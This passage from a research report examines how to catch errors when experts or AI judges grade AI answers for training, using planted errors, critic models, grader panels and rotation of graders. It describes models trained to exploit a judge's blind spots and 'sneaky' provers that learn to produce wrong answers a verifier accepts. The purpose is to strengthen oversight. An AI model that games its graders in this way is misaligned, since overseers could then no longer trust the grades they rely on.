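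Similarly, many countries require airport security to use a system that projects fake images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have caught one. The system is mainly for training and monitoring, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that contained a T and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the other Ts. False alarms did not increase, but this is weak evidence about grading, because students hardly ever mistake an L for a T, whereas experts often have to decide whether a questionable step is really wrong.

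The benefit was limited to the kinds of target that the researchers planted. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were of one letter, detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that planted targets did not make people inspect more items. People did look first at items resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain why the benefit was limited. Graders who often see planted unit errors may likewise check the units first without reading the rest more carefully.

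Planting errors in routine work adds fairly little grading. If 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, adding 100 planted errors raises the share of wrong answers from 1% to 10% and the amount of grading by a tenth. Raising the share to 50% would take 980 planted errors. But if the 100 errors are split evenly among ten kinds, each kind appears in slightly less than 1% of the answers, and the rarity of each kind seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An organiser may therefore do better to plant a few important kinds often, and change them from time to time, than to plant every known kind once.

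Graders should hear about the planted errors they missed, but confirming every correct answer they pass could make them less watchful. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in experiments that gave feedback after every display, probably because nearly all of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find.

All these experiments involved looking at images, which is a different task from following an argument, so the size of the effect in expert grading is uncertain.

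### Critic models

In 2024 OpenAI trained models to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs and explained each one as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors then checked that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

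Next, the contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a good critique from one that only sounded good. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the critic, CriticGPT. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were drawn from the pool of contractors who graded answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to people writing shorter reviews, but also mentioned gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.

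The critics also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people working alone did, and they raised more trivial objections. When contractors edited a critic's review, the result was about as thorough as the original and had fewer invented bugs, though still more than people produced alone. Critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, so a critic's catch rate is hard to interpret without its number of false alarms.

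OpenAI also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters judged only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had criticised, and a confident critique may sway its reader. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors that had already passed human grading and entered the training data.

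OpenAI did not train an assistant on grades produced with the critics' help, so the study gives no figure for the gap closed. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own, which an assistant could learn to exploit during training. They also say the inserted bugs were quite different from the errors models make naturally.

### Training a model to fool the checker

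Contractors can insert only the bugs they think of, but a model can use trial and error to find wrong answers that pass, even if no one knows beforehand why they pass. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) set this up as a game between two models. The prover earns a reward whenever the verifier answers "yes" to a question, whether or not "yes" is correct. The verifier earns a reward for answering correctly. Ideally, a prover can convince the verifier of every true case, and no prover can convince it of a false one.

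*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) adapted the game to written solutions. One model plays two roles. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the "sneaky" role. The verifier trains on an equal mix of solutions from both roles. Whenever the sneaky role finds a kind of error that passes, the verifier gets examples of it and can learn to reject it, and the sneaky role then has to find another kind.

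This is the same pressure that makes ordinary training dangerous, but here the developer knows which answers are wrong and can correct the verifier. The method requires questions with known answers. The sneaky prover also comes from the same model family as the helpful one, so a verifier that rejects its wrong answers may still accept errors from a more capable model.

A sneaky prover also has to work out the right answer in order to avoid it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) therefore gives it the right answer. The "legibility tax" is the accuracy a model loses when training also requires its solutions to be easy to check. To avoid this loss, one model solves the problem and another, the translator, turns the solution into a form that the verifier can check. The paper proves that at the game's equilibrium, the translator represents the solution faithfully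 and the verifier accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones. Real training may stop well short of an equilibrium, though, and if the sneaky translator stops improving, the verifier will look sounder than it is.

Human experts can't grade the huge number of answers that such training requires. However, an organiser could use questions with known answers to train a sneaky model against the reward model that imitates the experts, and then ask the experts to grade the wrong answers that the reward model scored highest. Any kind of error that the experts also tend to pass would be a good candidate for the next trial. These errors would be closer to the ones that optimisation produces than anything a planter is likely to write, at least in fields with enough known answers.

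### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

AI systems can now review a whole scientific paper, often for less than a dollar, which makes them attractive as error checkers. In 2026, several teams tested them with planted errors.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the improvement came from combining different systems.

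All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the study's preregistration (a public record of its plan) and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had left out other measures, but no system flagged this. If the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, at the rates he reports, the chance that at least one of the 100 errors went undetected by all of them would have been only about 1.5%. For expert grading, the obvious remedy is a list of what each type of answer must contain, such as the interactions that advice about a drug has to mention, so that graders can check for each item.

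Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about seven for every planted error it caught. Some of the other comments may have identified real problems in the original papers, but someone would have to check them all. Litvak also did not check every planted error by hand, and he notes that developers have since upgraded several of the models. The ranking of the models therefore matters less than the overall pattern.

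Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found similar results across a larger range of subjects. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, published in June, they planted errors in papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics. The best system caught 71.6% of the errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. The best system found 85% of errors in the design or analysis of experiments but only 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers. When the team offered a review system to the public, users voted on few of its comments. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 407 to 283, and an AI judge classified 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms.

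Logical errors seem harder to find, at least for small models. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a small model to follow up suspicious claims throughout a paper. It found 27% of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the strongest alternative they tested.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also had twelve systems review the unaltered papers. The best systems caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to the unaltered papers were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These false-alarm figures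 are shares of objections, so they don't show how often a system would reject a correct paper. A system that makes ten objections to every correct answer could cause many false rejections even if only a few of the objections are wrong.

A system's setup greatly affected how many errors it caught. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, either a one-sentence request for a review or detailed instructions. The detailed instructions raised its catch rate from 29% to 61% in astrophysics and from 34% to 73% in machine learning. Even then, it never fetched a cited paper, although it had access to them. A system that had to read the cited papers caught 47% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. Both experts and models may therefore need to show that they have done particular checks, since permission to do them isn't enough.

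All of these results concern planted errors. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested review systems on real mistakes as well. They used an AI model to insert 1,164 contradictions into versions of 257 papers on AI. Their own system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. They then tested it on withdrawn papers whose withdrawal notices explained the error. It identified exactly the same error in only 16% of cases, and a similar problem in 26%. The three other systems also did worse on the real mistakes.

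Part of this fall has causes other than the planting of errors. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, whereas the review systems were meant for machine learning. Some withdrawal notices were also too vague to match with a review. In one, the only detail was that a particular lemma had a flaw, so a review that criticised the same lemma did not count as an exact match. But the planted contradictions may have been unusually easy to spot, since human raters judged that 34% of a sample did not fit the surrounding sentences. Nguyen and colleagues raise a related concern that in their own test, errors written by one AI model may be the sort that other AI models detect. A catch rate of 70% on planted errors is therefore better treated as an upper estimate for real ones.

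### What hunting can close

Even a successful hunt may give only temporary protection if the AI's training continues. Suppose that, in the running example, hunters identify a kind of error that accounts for 80 of the 100 blind-spot errors, and that training graders to catch it cuts their pass rate for it from 60% to 5%. Graders still pass 60% of the other 20 errors, which are of a kind that nobody has identified.

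| Rounds of optimisation | False-pass rate without hunting | False-pass rate after one hunt | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 1 | 36% | 16% | 57% |
| 2 | 57% | 46% | 19% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% | 2% |

The unidentified kind of error makes up only 2% of wrong answers at first, but 20% after one round and 75% after two. An organiser who measured the benefit after one round would greatly overestimate it. As this kind becomes more common, it also becomes easier to find, so hunters should search new answers after every round. If they identified it after the first round, and training worked equally well against it, the false-pass rate would fall to 5% and stay there. These figures leave out correct answers, which would slow the shift, and assume that training graders works much better than it did for the *BMJ*'s reviewers.

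Hunting can therefore deal with errors that a planter can imagine or a hunter can recognise, if graders can learn to catch them. Where the right answers are known, a sneaky model can add errors that nobody imagined. The hardest case is an error that no one involved can recognise, like the mistake about cell division that all 12 experts in *EduPanel* accepted. A thirteenth expert with the same knowledge would have accepted it too. The AI judge did flag the mistake, but a referee who shared the experts' misunderstanding would have rejected the claim. If a human hunter had made the same claim to that referee, the hunter would have lost money under the pay rules above.

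## Choosing a panel whose members miss different things

Several experts can grade each answer independently, with a rule for combining their verdicts. This helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. A blind spot that only one grader has does little harm, because the others will usually catch the error, but if the whole panel shares it, extra graders mostly add cost.

### Effective panel size

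Suppose $J$ graders score each answer and the panel's grade is their average. A grader's error is the difference between their score and the score the answer deserves. Let these errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two graders' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the graders always make the same ones. The sum of the errors has $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, so the variance of their average is

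$$\frac{J\sigma^2+J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{J}\,\bigl[1+(J-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With $n$ independent graders it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The effective panel size is the value of $n$ that makes the two equal:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

Five graders whose errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.39$ are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.39), or about 1.95, independent graders. Ten such graders are equivalent to only 2.2, and a panel of any size stays below $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. With a correlation of 0.1, five graders would be equivalent to 3.6. Finding graders whose errors differ more is therefore likely to help more than adding similar graders.

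The figure of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together they were worth 2.18 independent votes, and any five of them were worth 1.96 on average. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

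These were AI judges, and people may well be less alike. Kohli's figures for human annotators were higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets. However, the correct answer in these datasets was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most of them made could not count as an error. None of these figures can replace measurements of specialists who grade AI answers.

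### Errors that the panel's own scores cannot reveal

If five experts each give a proof 8 out of 10, the proof may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and contain an error that all five overlooked. In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that all the graders share. They write each score as the answer's true quality plus the grader's error. Adding any amount to the quality and subtracting it from every grader's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

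Disagreement between graders does not measure the errors they share. Suppose each of $J$ graders makes an error that is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a private part $u$, all independent of one another. The average score then has an error variance of $\operatorname{Var}(c)+\operatorname{Var}(u)/J$, but the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores within the panel, is $\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$, which does not depend on $c$. A panel can therefore disagree constantly and still have a reliable average, or always agree and be badly wrong. To detect shared errors, the organiser needs evidence from outside the panel, such as planted errors or an automatic check.

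Afrin and Shihab also worked out how much a search can exploit a panel's errors. If a developer uses best-of-N selection on $K$ answers and the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected amount by which the chosen answer's average score exceeds its true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{J_{\text{eff}}}},$$

apart from any leniency that applies equally to every answer. With 16 answers, the limit is 2.4$\sigma$ for one grader, 1.7$\sigma$ for five graders with a correlation of 0.39, and 1.1$\sigma$ for five independent graders. The limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of $K$, so going from 16 answers to 256 raises it by 41%.

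This is fairly reassuring about best-of-N selection but much less so about training. The proof assumes that very large errors stay as rare as they would be under a normal distribution, even after the search has reacted to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab say it does not cover training in which the model keeps adapting to its graders. In the running example, each round of training makes blind-spot errors more common, which is the kind of change the proof assumes does not happen.

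In their own test, a panel of five AI judges tried to choose the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The panel was right 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges were. But it chose a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, while at least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37%. More elaborate ways of weighting the judges did not clearly beat a plain average.

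### How many graders should have to accept

When verdicts are pass or fail, the organiser has to decide how many passes an answer needs. The table gives the share of wrong answers that get through under four rules. Each grader passes 60% of the errors in their blind spot and 5% of other errors, as in the running example. Each also wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers, independently of the other graders.

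| Rule for accepting an answer | Wrong answers passed: blind spot of one grader only | Wrong answers passed: hard for all, missed independently | Wrong answers passed: all miss the same ones | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader decides | 5% or 60%, depending on the grader | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Two of three accept | 6% | 65% | 60% | 3% |
| All three accept | 0.15% | 22% | 60% | 27% |
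| Four of five accept | Under 0.1% | 34% | 60% | 8% |

Every panel in the table handles an error well when only one grader tends to miss it. Suppose instead that all three graders each miss an error 60% of the time. If they miss it independently, requiring all three to accept an answer cuts the pass rate from 60% to 22% (0.6³). If they all miss it in the same answers, the rate stays at 60% under any voting rule. Requiring three acceptances also rejects 27% of correct answers if each grader independently accepts 90% of them (1 − 0.9³). Yue and Vance's experiment with former capitals suggests that false rejections concentrated in one kind of question could teach a model to stop answering it.

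A simple majority is slightly worse than a single grader at catching errors that each grader misses more than half the time. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, describe a better rule, which they call a quorum. The panel rejects an answer when the share of objections reaches a threshold between the graders' catch rate and their false-rejection rate. In the example these rates are 40% and 10%. The halfway point is 25%, so a panel of five should reject an answer after two objections. This rule, the last in the table, passes fewer of the independently missed errors than a single grader does and also rejects fewer correct answers.

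These pass rates apply to one kind of error at a time. As optimisation continues, the overall false-pass rate moves towards the rate for the kind that gets past the panel most often. Suppose work passes only if all three graders accept it, and the graders miss blind-spot errors independently. In the running example, the false-pass rate starts at 2% and reaches 22% after one round. It is still 22% after two rounds, compared with 57% for one grader, so the panel has closed 62% of the gap. If the graders share the blind spot completely, the rate starts at 6% but reaches 60%, and the panel has closed none of the gap.

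A panel can save work by calling on a third grader only when the first two disagree. This gives the same verdicts as a majority of three, but only 18% of correct answers need the third reading. The third grader can either give another blind verdict or examine the specific disagreement, which is usually called arbitration. Arbitration suits errors that take unusual knowledge to spot, because one grader with a good reason can prevail over several who noticed nothing.

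### What double reading has achieved in radiology

Radiologists have tested these rules on real cases for decades. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviews 46 studies in which a second person read the same images. Some of the studies treated a case as abnormal if either reader reported an abnormality, which corresponds to passing an answer only if both graders accept it.

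In a study of breast MRI scans, double reading raised the share of cancers caught from 80% to 91% but lowered the share of healthy cases correctly cleared from 88% to 81%. Two readers with the same individual rates but independent errors would have caught 96% and cleared 77%. The actual readers tended to miss the same cancers, which reduced the benefit of a second reading, but they also tended to raise the same false alarms, which limited the increase in false alarms.

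Other studies found little or no benefit from a second reader. When two radiologists read 994 barium enemas (X-rays of the bowel) together, they caught 76% of abnormalities, the same as one reader, and cleared fewer healthy patients. In a study of CT scans of the colon, a second reader raised the number of cancers found from 11 to 12 and the number of false positives from 5 to 10. Specialists who reread 1,081 emergency head scans made clinically significant changes to only 0.4% of the reports. Geijer and Geijer concluded that hospitals should probably reserve double reading for high-risk examinations. For AI answers, the equivalent would be to reserve large panels for cases where experts missed many errors in a planted-error trial.

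Readers also seem to catch more when they work separately. In a study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, one reader caught 33% of cancers, two independent readers caught 46%, and two readers who had to agree caught 37%. The independent pair also raised more false alarms, so part of the difference may come from a lower threshold for reporting cancer. Even so, graders should record their verdicts before they discuss an answer, because discussion can remove the differences that make a panel useful.

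Larger groups do better, but by less than they would if their members' errors were independent. Wolf and colleagues combined the verdicts of 101 radiologists on 182 mammograms. On average, a radiologist recalled 76% of the women with cancer for more tests and 34% of those without. Depending on the threshold for recall, a group of five could either catch 86% of cancers with about the same false alarm rate, or cut false alarms to 23% while catching about as many cancers. A majority vote of five readers with the average radiologist's rates and independent errors would have achieved both improvements at once, catching about 91% of cancers with 21% false alarms. Adding readers beyond about nine made little difference.

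A panel can also reduce one type of error much more than the other. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) combined the verdicts of 13 chiropractors and radiologists on 300 X-rays of the lower spine. Majority voting clearly reduced false alarms at every group size. In the main analysis, however, groups of three or five did not catch significantly more abnormalities than their average member, although a second statistical test did find a gain. Overall accuracy alone would not show this difference, which matters a great deal when the aim is to stop wrong answers from passing.

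### First Proof's second batch

The closest thing to a model for expert panels on AI answers is the second batch of First Proof, a trial of AI systems on research mathematics. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. One system failed to answer one problem for technical reasons, leaving 39 solutions to grade.

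The people who wrote the problems suggested referees, and the organisers recruited 30, three for each problem. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees worked at a two-day meeting at Harvard in June 2026. They could ask each other to clarify a mathematical point, but had to reach their own judgement. An editorial board then turned the reports into one verdict.

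Referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Some were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the organisers told them to count revisions as minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix any error or gap without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations.

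A shared rule like this reduces disagreements that arise only because some graders are stricter than others. It also keeps graders from rejecting correct answers for poor style. But it allows a solution with a real mathematical error to pass. The published results therefore distinguish minor revisions that concern only citations from those that concern the mathematics. Anyone who trains a model on such grades should keep that distinction, or the model will get the same reward for a solution with a mathematical gap as for one with a missing reference.

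The board rated 5 solutions as essentially flawless, 12 as needing minor revisions, and 3 as needing major revisions, and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed.

Solutions often covered the routine parts in great detail but the hardest step only briefly, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments". Others cited papers that did not contain the result, and referees found missing or incorrect citations in more than half of the solutions. One system quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. Another solution claimed that a result holds everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, and the whole argument depended on the stronger claim. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have had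 trouble isolating this error, but all three referees recommended rejection.

The editors' summaries describe no solution that one referee passed and another failed. The disagreements they do describe were between neighbouring grades. On a problem about matroids, for instance, the referees debated whether to reject a solution or ask for major revisions. The solution relied on a "fact" that it wrongly attributed to the literature, but the referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time considering how to prove it.

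This agreement is encouraging, but it can't show how many errors all the referees missed. They specialised in the same areas, worked in the same place, and were largely chosen from lists by the same problem authors. Planting a few wrong proofs among the 39 would have given some idea of how often they all missed an error. The AI systems also hadn't been trained against these referees, so the results show how well the panel handled ordinary AI errors, not errors optimised to get past it.

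### Which differences to look for

A panel needs at least one specialist in the exact subfield. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the risk of grading without one. In this benchmark of 77 research-level mathematics problems, each problem's author normally grades the AI answers on a scale from 0 to 3. To check reliability, other mathematicians also graded answers to 18 of the problems, giving 144 comparisons between graders. Two graders gave the same score in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point in 89.6%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40. Graders nearly always agreed on whether the final result was correct (94%), but much less often on whether the logic was flawed (67%).

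Some of the disagreement arose because the second graders marked an answer wrong when they did not know that a result the AI cited exists and applies. In First Proof, the cited result often did not exist. A grader from a neighbouring field may be unable to tell an obscure theorem from an invented one, and if every grader must accept an answer for it to pass, that grader's doubts will cause correct answers to be rejected. It would be better to let such a grader ask for the source and have the specialist decide whether the result exists and applies.

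Radiology also offers some support for matching graders to the subfield. Geijer and Geijer found that specialists in a particular part of the body often changed the reports of more general radiologists. Many of the studies they reviewed treated the specialist's opinion as the truth, which exaggerates the benefit. But when a later diagnosis showed which reading was right, the specialist's was more accurate in 84% of cases in a study of brain and spine scans and 90% in a study of children.

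Once the panel has expertise in the subfield, the other members should differ in how they learned the subject. Two graders from one research group may have picked up the same shortcuts. A statistician who reviews a medical answer, or an engineer who reviews a physicist's derivation, could question a step that people in the field take for granted. Such graders may be less accurate overall, which can reduce the benefit of combining grades. Kurvers and colleagues cite earlier work in which combined decisions beat the best member of a group when the members were similarly accurate, but not when their accuracy differed greatly.

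Graders can also check an answer in different ways, which costs less than recruiting people from different backgrounds. The faults in First Proof suggest one way to divide the work. One grader could open every cited source and confirm that it contains the claimed result. Another could start by trying to prove the hardest step without looking at the solution, and a third could look for a counterexample or recalculate a special case. No study in this report tests this arrangement with experts, but it fits the finding that people notice what they are looking for and often miss the rest.

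AI graders also add variety to a panel. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. Each model listed its five most probable diagnoses, while physicians gave either a single diagnosis or a ranked list. A scoring rule combined the answers. Depending on the model, an individual physician included the correct diagnosis in 30 to 38% of the cases where the model left it out, and the model included it in 31 to 51% of the cases where the physician left it out. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the group's accuracy more than adding another physician did.

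The models were early ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so these percentages are out of date. A mixed panel should also be expected to gain less in grading than in diagnosis. There are thousands of possible wrong diagnoses, so people and models who err for different reasons will usually name different ones, and no single mistake collects many votes. A pass-or-fail grader can be wrong about a bad answer only by passing it, so an expert and an AI who miss an error for unrelated reasons still cast the same wrong vote.

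AI graders from different companies can still make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an error correlation of 0.56 between three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI picking the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open-weight models, at about 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective panel size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The larger panel did better on a second dataset, about safety, but greater independence is not worth having if it makes a panel less accurate.

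An AI grader may also share errors with the model it grades. In First Proof, two systems built on the same OpenAI model attempted a probability problem. Both relied on much the same pair of unproved lemmas and attributed them to sources that do not contain them. Schmitt and colleagues also saw different models use the same faulty shortcut. It therefore seems sensible to choose an AI grader from a different family than the model in training, and then to measure whether their errors differ.

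Giving an AI grader a vote is often the wrong way to use it. In *EduPanel*, the AI judge flagged the mistake about cell division, but the experts would have outvoted it 12 to 1. When an AI grader raises a specific objection, an organiser can instead ask an arbitrator to check the disputed step against a textbook or other source.

### Estimating how often graders miss the same errors

To estimate $\rho$, an organiser needs answers whose correctness is known, such as those in a planted-error trial. Each grader judges every answer independently, and the organiser records a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one. The correlation between two graders' records is their error correlation, and $\rho$ is the average of these correlations over all pairs of graders.

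For example, suppose two graders each miss 30 of 100 wrong answers and both miss the same 20. If their misses were independent, they would have about 9 in common. The correlation is

$$\frac{0.20-0.30\times0.30}{0.30\times0.70}\approx0.52.$$

Five graders with this average correlation would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent graders. The organiser should calculate this separately for correct answers, because graders who miss the same errors may not reject the same correct answers. A hundred answers give only a rough estimate of correlation, within about 0.2 either way for two graders whose true correlation is zero.

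The mix of errors also affects $\rho$. In the running example, suppose graders miss blind-spot errors independently. Before optimisation, $\rho$ across all wrong answers is still 0.29, because every grader finds the same kind of error difficult. After two rounds, nearly all the wrong answers are of that kind, and $\rho$ falls to 0.07. If the graders instead miss exactly the same blind-spot errors, $\rho$ rises from 0.55 to 0.99. An estimate from ordinary answers can therefore be badly wrong for optimised ones. Where there is enough data, the organiser should calculate $\rho$ within each kind of error, and should repeat the trial as the model changes.

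Mistakes in the answer key can make the estimate of $\rho$ too high or too low. Afrin and Shihab show that random mistakes in the key look like errors shared by all the graders, which raises the estimate. In Hossain and colleagues' data, randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels raised it only from 0.208 to 0.226. The problem is more serious if the people who wrote the key share the panel's blind spot, because their common mistakes then count as correct verdicts and the estimate comes out too low.

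Even an accurate average can hide a group of graders who share a blind spot. Hossain and colleagues simulated a blind spot in part of a panel of ten AI judges. They reversed the correct labels on questions where judges with a known bias had supported the other answer. With 20% of labels reversed, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look like 6.0 independent judges instead of 3.4, but verdicts backed by at least three quarters of the judges were right only 79% of the time.

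For this reason, the organiser should also count how many wrong answers the panel passes under the decision rule it will actually use, separately for each kind of error. This count requires no assumption about how members' misses correlate, but it does require a fair number of answers, since a panel that passes none of 100 planted errors could still pass 3% of similar errors in the long run.

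## Rotating graders and holding some back

A panel needs several verdicts on every answer. An organiser who can afford only one verdict per answer can still use a pool of graders by rotating them across answers and keeping some out of training altogether. Rotation makes it harder for a model to adapt to any one grader, and the graders kept out of training can show when the model has adapted to the rest.

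### Why a fixed grader becomes easier to exploit

Because training makes the errors that graders accept more common, a grader whose habits never change passes a growing share of the wrong answers.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied how long this takes with AI judges. They taught a small model to occasionally give several kinds of worthless answer, then trained it on a judge's verdicts. For each kind, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, the kind with the highest product took hold first, whereas the kind the judge accepted most often did so in only six.

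The time this took was roughly inversely proportional to the product, so an error that is half as common takes about twice as long to take hold. The kinds of error with the lowest products did not take hold within the 300 training steps. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a model rarely earns a reward by being right. An organiser with few spare graders should therefore rotate them first on the questions the model usually gets wrong.

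Statisticians have a similar problem with test sets. A developer holds some data back from training to test the finished model, but often looks at the test results and changes the model in response. The final model is then partly fitted to the test data, and its score is too high. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of this problem. The amount of data its efficient method needs grows with the square root of the number of questions asked of the data, so four times as many questions require about twice as much data.

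In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues extended the theory to test sets that developers use repeatedly. They count it as a use when developers check the test set to decide whether to stop training, even though the model never trains on that data.

A pool of graders is like a test set because a few people stand in for all the experts who might have judged the answers. The more training depends on their verdicts, the more closely the model fits those particular people's judgments. Fresh graders can correct this, but only for errors that other experts would catch. The theory behind test sets is about whether results on a sample match the population it came from. Here the population is the field's experts, so if they all have the same blind spot, fresh graders from that field will not reveal it.

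### Random assignment with ten graders

Suppose there are ten graders, each with one private blind spot. A grader passes 60% of the errors in their own blind spot and 5% of all others. If the organiser assigns each answer to a grader at random, the pass rate for an error in any one of these blind spots is

$$0.1\times60\%+0.9\times5\%=10.5\%.$$

This takes no more grading than using one grader. A majority vote of three graders drawn at random from the same ten would pass about 2.3% of these errors and require three times as much grading. If all ten graders share the blind spot, the pass rate stays at 60% however the organiser assigns the answers.

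The table shows both cases over the same rounds of copying as in the running example. Each private blind spot accounts for 1% of the model's wrong answers at the start. The last two columns add a shared blind spot, which also starts at 1%.

| Rounds of optimisation | Private only: one fixed grader | Private only: random assignment | With a shared blind spot: one fixed grader | With a shared blind spot: random assignment |
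|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 11% | 6.0% | 16% | 11% |
| 2 | 38% | 6.8% | 46% | 34% |
| 3 | 57% | 7.8% | 58% | 55% |

When graders have only private blind spots, random assignment closes 86% of the gap after three rounds. Adding a single shared blind spot, starting at one wrong answer in a hundred, reduces that to 6%. Before optimisation, random assignment makes no difference in either case, because it does not make the average grader more accurate. A planted-error trial on ordinary answers would therefore show no benefit from random assignment.

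Random assignment also reduces the effect of one grader's unusual strictness. If one grader in ten rejects 60% of the correct answers that use an unfamiliar method, and the others reject 10%, the average false-rejection rate for those answers is 15%. The grading then pushes the model away from the method much less than it would if the strict grader marked every answer.

Long grading turns are riskier than short ones. A grader who handles three rounds alone is a fixed grader for those rounds, and the false-pass rate can reach 57% before the next one takes over. It should also be hard to predict the grader from the question. If one cardiologist grades every question about the heart, the model can learn to make the mistakes that person tends to accept, and only on heart questions. Random assignment therefore needs several graders in each subfield.

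In most training, a reward model that imitates the graders scores the model's answers. If the reward model learned from all ten graders, it should roughly reproduce their average. But it is a fixed grader with its own blind spots, and replacing the human graders has no effect until the developer retrains it on the new graders' verdicts.

### An experiment with changing criteria

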